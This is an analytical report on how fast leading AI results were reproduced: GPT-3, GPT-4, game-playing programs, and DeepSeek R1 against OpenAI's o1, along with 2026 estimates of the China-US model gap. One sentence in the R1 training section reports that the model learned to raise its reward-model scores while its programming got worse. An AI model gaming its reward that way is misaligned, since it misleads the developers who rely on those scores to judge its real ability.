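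The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell quickly. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Much of the saving came from using Nvidia A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the estimates are $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. OPT-175B also had a smaller core team, with 11 people compared with 25 for GPT-3.

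Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a group could afford more mistakes and might need only four people with two years of full-time experience between them. He was 85% confident that no university, state laboratory, very small company or independent group had built a known model of this kind on its own in the two years after GPT-3. They needed a partner company with money and machine learning experience.

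In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao reviewed 26 large pre-trained models from China, some of which generated images or video instead of text. They stressed the close cooperation between government, industry and universities. Huawei developed PanGu-α with a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, and the start-up Zhipu AI paid for the chips that Tsinghua University used for GLM-130B. These partnerships fit Cottier's finding that sponsored compute was one of the main things that sped projects up. Because the survey covers so many models, it is better evidence of how Chinese groups organised their work than of how long any single reproduction took.

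Cottier warns that many of his estimates could be off by a factor of ten, that he generalised from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest more on intuition than on hard evidence. The dates are much more reliable than the explanations.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3's. OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, so nobody could claim to have reproduced it by matching its parameter count. The index covers this period and gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8. The table shows the models relevant to dating its reproduction.

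| Model | Country | Release date | Score | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | United States | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | United States | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | 12 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | China | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | United States | 23 July 2024 | 127.8 | 16 | 38 |
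| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | France | 24 July 2024 | 128.3 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | China | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | 18 | 7.8 |

Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal, so it concludes that China matched GPT-4 in May 2024, after 14 months. The matching model, DeepSeek-V2, scored 0.2 points below GPT-4. Requiring a higher score would add four months, because the first Chinese model to score above GPT-4 was Qwen2.5-72B. Neither rule is obviously better, because the 90% intervals for GPT-4 (119 to 130) and DeepSeek-V2 (118 to 128) overlap too much to show which model was stronger.

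The choice of GPT-4 version also matters. OpenAI's June 2023 update scored only 121.7, well below DeepSeek-V2. A user who knew GPT-4 through that update could reasonably have thought in May 2024 that China had passed it.

The true date might also be earlier than the one in the table, because the index has no score for Qwen1.5-72B, which Alibaba released in February 2024. The score is probably missing because too few of the model's test results were available. Alibaba's next model, Qwen2-72B, matched GPT-4 under the one-point rule in June, so Qwen1.5-72B was probably somewhat weaker, but that is a guess.

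Mistral Large 2 was the first model from continental Europe to pass GPT-4, and its date is uncertain too. Mistral released one version in July 2024 and another in November. The edition of the index used in the table gives both versions the same score, while Epoch AI's other table from the same period uses the November date. The French delay is therefore either 16 or 20 months.

Whether Britain or France was first in Europe depends on how Google DeepMind is classified. In the same data, Epoch AI lists the company's models as both American and British, and the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3. Counting it as British would put Europe's delay at 14 months, the same as China's. But a 2026 edition of the data lists Google DeepMind as American only, which would make France first.

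Other American companies were also slow to match GPT-4, which led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus was the first model from an American rival to score higher. Meta took 16 months, releasing Llama 3.1-405B one day before Mistral released its model. If the fastest American rival took almost 12 months, then China was only two to seven months behind it, and the rest of China's delay was common to everyone outside OpenAI.

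### Publication, a known target and compute

Published methods helped groups reproduce GPT-3, but mostly saved them small amounts of time and money. Rethink Priorities estimated that releasing all of a model's training settings saves a group reproducing it about 8% of the compute. EleutherAI saved about a month by reusing GPT-3's settings. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks, so secrecy about code seems to have hurt EleutherAI, the weaker group, more.

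The timing of publication could matter more than the details disclosed. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published GPT-3 about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back Gopher's paper for about nine months. He thinks both delays slowed other groups significantly, though he didn't try to measure by how much.

China matched GPT-4's scores in 14 to 18 months, compared with 26 months for GPT-3, even though OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail and withheld almost all of this for GPT-4. This is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't work, because much else had changed by 2023. ChatGPT had drawn money and attention to language models, Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, and DeepMind had published a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text. Followers could also pay to use GPT-4 and study its answers. Two cases are too few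 to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of secrecy.

There is stronger evidence that having a known target speeds up reproduction. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute to build a model like GPT-3 before it appeared, but did not realize how useful it would be or how predictable the gains from making language models larger were. Once OpenAI had shown this, DeepMind built Gopher within seven months. In the cases Cottier studied, publicity about GPT-3's abilities was the most important factor speeding up reproduction, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source tools.

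Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its research on the effects of scale, another group would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how long the strictest kind of reproduction, independent discovery, would have taken. But it refers to any group in the world, most likely another leading laboratory, so it doesn't show how long a Chinese or French group would have needed alone.

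Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect of knowing that something can be done to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Another is reasoning models, which several companies built within months of OpenAI's o1.

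Followers who know that a result is possible still need the chips to reproduce it. The same essay points out that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing. In practice, followers also need experiments to find out which ideas work. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't remove most of the compute needed for research. The essay concludes that followers probably can't fully make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, although it describes its evidence as limited.

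DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training compute, which seems to contradict this. But it did so 14 months later, when better methods had greatly reduced the compute needed for the same ability, and a lead in compute would have let an American company use those methods on a larger scale. More compute also didn't guarantee a better model. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released in September 2023, used nearly four times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V2 and scored 14 points lower.

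## How quickly were reinforcement-learning results reproduced?

Chinese groups took 14 to 26 months to match the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4. In January 2025, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on many tests, about four months after OpenAI announced it. Reasoning models owe most of their advantage to reinforcement learning, so reinforcement-learning results may be faster to reproduce than pre-training results. Game-playing programs offer an earlier test of this, because other groups had been trying to match DeepMind's since 2016.

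### Go

Most of these programs learned by self-play, playing against copies of themselves and learning from the results. In Go, a neural network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to explore several hundred possible continuations with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which usually finds better moves than the network alone. After the game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to what the search found, and its estimate of winning closer to the actual result. The improved network then plays the next round. Self-play works without human examples, but requires a way to play millions of games quickly and determine who won.

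Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many for a program to win by checking every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from 30 million positions played by human experts and then from self-play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games.

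The Chinese internet company Tencent responded to AlphaGo with a program called Fine Art, which could beat professionals about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In March 2017, Fine Art won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Japan, and beat the Japanese professional Ryo Ichiriki. In January 2018, it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, after giving him a two-stone head start. But Fine Art and AlphaGo never played each other, and Tencent published little about Fine Art's training, so it is unclear whether Fine Art matched the AlphaGo of 2016 and, if so, whether it needed more compute.

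AlphaGo Zero is a better test because DeepMind described the method in detail but didn't release the program. Facebook released its version, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018, about seven months after DeepMind's paper. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo reached a superhuman level after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs. It won all 20 games against leading professionals. Tencent released PhoenixGo the same month. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes PhoenixGo as a strong program that uses AlphaGo Zero's architecture and comes with a trained network. An American company and a Chinese one took about the same time to reproduce a British laboratory's work.

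Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, began a third reproduction, Leela Zero, in late 2017. He had far less hardware than DeepMind, so volunteers donated time on their graphics cards, and the training took years instead of days.

The compute needed to train a superhuman Go program fell quickly. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote KataGo, a program that learns by self-play, starting from random moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares its training with that of ELF OpenGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero.

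| Program | Developer | Hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind, Britain | 5,000 Google TPUs for several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook, United States | 2,000 Nvidia V100s for 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | David Wu, United States | up to 28 Nvidia V100s for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

Google's and Nvidia's chips do different amounts of work in a year, so the first total isn't directly comparable with the other two. KataGo and ELF OpenGo used the same chip, and KataGo surpassed ELF's final version with about a fiftieth of the compute.

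Part of the saving came from playing more games, since each finished game gives only one win-or-loss result to learn from, however carefully the program played it. On a quarter of its turns, KataGo ran a full search of 600 to 1,000 positions and kept the result for training. On the rest it searched only 100 to 200 positions, to finish the game sooner. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end. After a loss, this showed which area the network had misjudged, which the result alone could not. KataGo also gets some Go-specific inputs that AlphaZero did without, so it matched the playing strength but did not repeat DeepMind's demonstration that the rules alone were enough.

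### Video games

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time and can see only part of the map. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players with each of the game's three races. DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each agent. Some agents trained only to exploit the weaknesses of the others.

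Tencent published its own program, TStarBot-X, in November 2020. It used far less compute than AlphaStar and could compete with expert human players, but it played just one of the three races, so it matched AlphaStar only in part. Tencent's researchers also found that faithfully copying AlphaStar's published method failed with so much less compute, and that they needed new training techniques to compensate.

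OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a five-a-side battle game, in April 2019 after about ten months of training. In August 2019, a Tencent program beat a team of professionals at Honor of Kings, Tencent's own similar game for phones, at an exhibition in Kuala Lumpur. A November 2020 paper reported 40 wins in 42 matches against professionals, with a choice of 40 characters compared with 17 for OpenAI Five. But Honor of Kings has shorter matches and simpler controls, and the two programs could not play each other. Tencent had solved a problem of the same type, which is weaker evidence than matching the same result.

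MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, learned Go, chess and Atari video games without being given the rules. *MiniZero* (2023), a study comparing AlphaZero with MuZero, cites an open reimplementation by Werner Duvaud dated the same year. Reproducing MuZero's scores also requires paying for the training. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, published EfficientZero in October 2021. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it scored nearly twice as high as human testers on average. MuZero's main runs reached much higher scores but used about 50,000 times as much play. EfficientZero therefore improved on MuZero at learning from little data but didn't try to match its best scores. Because its team spanned China and the United States, it is also a poor measure of the gap between them.

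### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The post reported that the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 American students in AIME, a qualifying contest for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, that day and the full model in December.

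In the announcement, OpenAI disclosed the central idea, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, a long working-out before the final answer. OpenAI also reported that results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, and it published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. In a talk that October, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three OpenAI researchers described how the model split problems into steps and corrected its own errors.

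OpenAI withheld almost everything else a follower would want, including the model's size, the training algorithm, the questions, how it scored answers, and the compute. It also hid the model's reasoning from users, which made it much harder to train a rival on that reasoning. Willison (2024), a software developer, drew attention to these hidden "reasoning tokens" on launch day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

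DeepSeek released a preview called R1-Lite on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. In the comparison in *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite scored 52.5% on AIME against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% against 85.5% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. It did worse than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions, practical coding and logic puzzles. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* points out that R1-Lite showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a summary. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that the preview had fewer parameters than the model DeepSeek released two months later.

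### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, and in September *Nature* published a version expanded during peer review. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It had pre-trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

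The first model, R1-Zero, was experimental and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. At each training step, it received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked the answers by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for following the required format.

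DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compares the 16 answers to the same question. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that stop any one step from changing the model too much. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward is simply 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.9. If all 16 are wrong, they have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question.

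The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO omits the second model, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, a carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well, so GRPO's main benefits were these savings and easier setup.

After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, and it went back to check its work more often. But its reasoning mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages, starting again from the base model. The table shows each stage's AIME score and its score on ArenaHard, in which another model judges the quality of answers to open-ended requests.

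| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples, made largely with Dev2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 92.3 |

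To make the first examples, DeepSeek took correct answers from R1-Zero, had its V3 model rewrite them more readably, and asked people to check the results. For the large set, it kept only Dev2's correct answers to reasoning questions, about 600,000, and added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. In the last stage, separate reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, which can't be checked with a rule. DeepSeek limited that part to the final 400 steps because the model otherwise learned to raise its reward scores while its programming got worse.

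DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, AlphaGo's method, but it failed because text has far too many possible continuations and a half-finished answer is hard to evaluate. Reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, gave no meaningful improvement on AIME. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

### Cost and training data

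The peer-reviewed version added DeepSeek's training cost of $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at a rental price of $2 an hour. About two-thirds of this went on R1-Zero. The figure leaves out salaries, preliminary experiments with a smaller model, and the base model, V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives about $5.6 million for V3's training, so the reasoning stages added roughly a twentieth to that.

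DeepSeek also addressed the suspicion that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages in V3's pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but it denied adding such text on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so it can't have included o1's reasoning.

In another experiment, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, also before o1. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 7.9% to 22.3%. This shows that the method can produce reasoning without o1's outputs, though DeepSeek ran the experiment itself and outsiders cannot inspect all of R1's data. R1 is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek could do the reinforcement learning independently, but weaker evidence that it built the underlying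 model independently.

### R1's scores against o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. It had difficulty using OpenAI's service from mainland China and took most of o1's scores from official reports, so the test conditions for the two models may have differed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
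| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics, new questions | 80% | 75% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on the first mathematics test and on competitive programming. It was slightly behind on the 2025 contest, which is a fairer test because it took place after R1's release. The largest gap was in factual recall, which depends mostly on pre-training. DeepSeek seems to have reproduced o1's reinforcement learning more fully than the pre-trained model on which OpenAI built o1.

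Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. It scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on a 500-question version of MATH, close to o1 on both, and could also reason about images. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot rewarded correct final answers and used neither tree search nor a second model to judge unfinished answers, though it began with a round of imitation training and penalised needlessly long answers. Moonshot didn't release the weights, so outsiders had less chance to check its scores. Still, the fact that two companies published similar methods within days of each other suggests that any group with a strong enough base model could have done the same.

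### Why four months was enough

DeepSeek had a head start. Its researchers had introduced GRPO in early 2024, in work on mathematical reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces R1 to a weakness of that work, which depended on example solutions that took a long time to collect. When OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and was well on the way to a base model of the right size. DeepSeek learned from the announcement that the approach would work at scale, and the extra compute was small compared with that used for pre-training.

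Contest problems were also a convenient task because a program can check the answers with very little computation. This gives training a clear signal and makes any success easy to demonstrate. DeepSeek took four months to match o1 on problems of this type.

The length of the delay also depends on the dates chosen. R1 came only 34 days after the December version of o1, the one DeepSeek compared it with. But OpenAI had begun its work well before September 2024. Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, 14 months before R1. A commenter in *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, an online discussion of R1-Lite, cited the excitement over DeepSeek having "already matched" a newly announced model as an example of people's poor sense of AI timelines.

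### Do reinforcement-learning results travel faster?

The table gives the delay for each pair, counted from the leader's publication or public match.

| Leader's result | Follower's result | Delay in months | Same achievement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Fine Art, March 2017 | 12 | Probably, but the programs never met |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo and PhoenixGo, May 2018 | 7 | Yes, for strength against humans |
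| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Tencent's Honor of Kings program, August 2019 or November 2020 | 4 or 19 | No, a different game |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | TStarBot-X, November 2020 | 13 | In part, with one race of three |
| MuZero, November 2019 | EfficientZero, October 2021 | 23 | No, a different aim |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-Lite, November 2024 | 2 | In mathematics only |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 | Yes, for reasoning |

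The cases close to true reproductions took 2 to 13 months, compared with 14 to 26 months for matching the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4. This gives some support to the inference, but the cases differ in too many ways to settle it. Even a partial StarCraft result took 13 months, about as long as China took to match GPT-4. Failed attempts also rarely lead to a paper, so the successful ones look more typical than they are.

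For language models, the comparison is also misleading because reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, so timing R1 from o1's announcement leaves out the work on V3. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 as a competitor to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, so DeepSeek was about seven months behind on the pre-trained model and four on the reasoning. Seven months is much shorter than China's delay in matching GPT-4, so delays were falling for pre-trained models as well. By the usual rule of thumb, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 as a whole and speculatively guesses ten times that for o1, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o.

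Attempts to copy R1 show the same dependence. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists projects at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Berkeley and Fudan University that reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour in small models, in Fudan's case with about 300 lines of core code. Matching R1's scores was much harder. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the more competitive attempts, several of which, including Skywork-OR1 and DeepScaleR, began with models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero instead started from the company's own base model.

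DeepSeek measured how much training on R1's answers helped. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6%. Other groups adopted the reinforcement-learning method within weeks because DeepSeek had published it, but their models' performance came mainly from R1 itself.

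In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, put the overall Chinese lag at about six and a half months, longer than the lag for R1. If reinforcement-learning results were always reproduced quickly, the overall lag should have shrunk as companies came to rely more on reinforcement learning. Results seem to be reproduced quickly when a program can check the answers, the method is known or easy to guess, and the follower already has a strong enough model or enough compute to start from. In StarCraft, Tencent met the first two conditions but lacked the compute.

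## How far are Chinese models behind American ones overall, and why do estimates differ?

Analysts in 2026 put the best Chinese models from a few weeks to nine months behind the best American ones, and some put the gap at only 3%. Most of these figures come from real scores and correct arithmetic. They differ because the analysts used different tests, compared different models and measured on different days.

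### The main estimates

Epoch AI, which has the longest series of estimates, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was the 14 months China took to match GPT-4. Every model that led Epoch AI's index in those years was American. Epoch AI left out the first model in its data from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. By December 2025 the lag was again above average, at about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI released in April.

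Epoch AI also noticed that the gap between the two countries closely resembled the gap between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. Many figures for China are actually figures for open-weight models. The two gaps are usually similar, but they can differ because Alibaba also sells closed models and some American companies publish weights.

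CAISI, the US government's testing body, has tested a series of Chinese models as they came out. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model to date (CAISI, 2025), but the model did worse at software repair and cyber tasks than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released more than five months earlier. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

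Epoch AI's scores for the same summer show a similar gap. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was at a level that the American frontier had passed in December 2025. The two organisations use different formulas and mostly different tests, so their agreement to within about a month is good evidence for the size of the gap at that time.

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The votes produce a rating for each model, as in chess. The index put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7%. The company ratings in the same chapter include 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek, which puts Alibaba 3.6% below Anthropic.

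Neither percentage means much, because the zero point of a chess-style scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the 3.6% would shrink to 2.2%. Converting the 54 points between Anthropic and Alibaba into votes is more useful. People would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. That is a small lead, but many voters ask questions that both models can answer well, which gives a stronger model little chance to stand out.

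Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial company Bloomberg, measures the gap using LiveBench, a public ranking of language models by test score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models had trailed by 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, then by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By October the gap was 3%, Mint reported. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, and ranked sixth in the world. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. Bloomberg's analysts warned that rankings can change fast and that the smaller gap didn't mean Chinese companies would overtake American ones.

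The same DeepSeek model did far worse on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At the end of October, V4.1 Flash scored 32 and the leading American model scored 58, a gap of 45%, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A percentage gap on one test therefore can't measure the overall gap between two countries.

### Kimi K3: the lead that disappeared for a weekend

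Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. It cited Arena, where K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). K3 also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in general text and cost 40% less. Axios noted that American companies had newer systems on the way and that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling its models.

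Other results from the first few days were also strong. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3 within three points of Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task.

Broader measures gave a longer lag. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the nearest American models, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also fitted trend lines to that index and estimated a lag of 2.9 months. In Epoch AI's first tests, K3 scored lower on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

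*On Kimi K3* rejected the Axios headline and estimated that K3 was at least four months behind American models, and most likely six. Its best argument was that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 had about 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a better score was expected. On this reading, Chinese models had kept improving at their usual pace, and the American lead was about as long as before.

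*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing bodies, gave no official estimate of how far K3 lags overall. It covered only cyber skills, where K3 was well behind.

The excitement had some basis. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that almost nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A buyer who needs those tasks done may not care much that a model is six months behind in mathematics.

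K3 was one of many models whose release some people treated as the moment China caught up. *On Kimi K3* lists ten earlier releases since R1 that some people treated, or might have treated, the same way. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to the lasting shock of R1 and a habit of confusing frontier capability with other things, such as ambitious plans or a few striking examples.

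### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the standings at the end of 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on 23 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 44 for K3. That score ranked fourth in the world, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot had mostly made the model better at carrying out long tasks, and only a little better at hard science. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, the score rose from 13% to 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it rose from 47% to 52%, and on a physics test called CritPt it rose from 23% to 25%.

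The table follows the Artificial Analysis index through the year.

| Date (2026) | Version of the index | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | v4 series | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 July | v4 series | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 3 |
| 24 October | v4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
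| 28 October | v5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Late November | v5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The April scores, from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), can't be compared with the October ones because the company changed its tests in between. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, while its much stronger successor, K3, scored 44 on the version in use in October.

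Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By then, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ahead of Moonshot's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The gap looks much smaller in time. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises his record. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from an earlier closed model that scored at least as well to the release of the open weights. He uses the Progress Index, a second scale that Artificial Analysis launched alongside v5 to compare models from different years.

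On this record, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days, counting from Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Kimi K3 had trailed by 95 days and DeepSeek's R1 by 130. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, while K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

The same Chinese model was 18 points behind on one scale and about three months behind on another. Both figures can be right because Anthropic made a large jump with Fable 5.2, and a large jump adds many points to the gap but only a few weeks to the time lag.

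Estimates of the lag at the end of 2026 still varied. Tom's Hardware guessed that it could reach nine months if American restrictions on chips and distillation slowed Chinese companies down. It started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and also cited Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had measured only cyber skills. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind overall.

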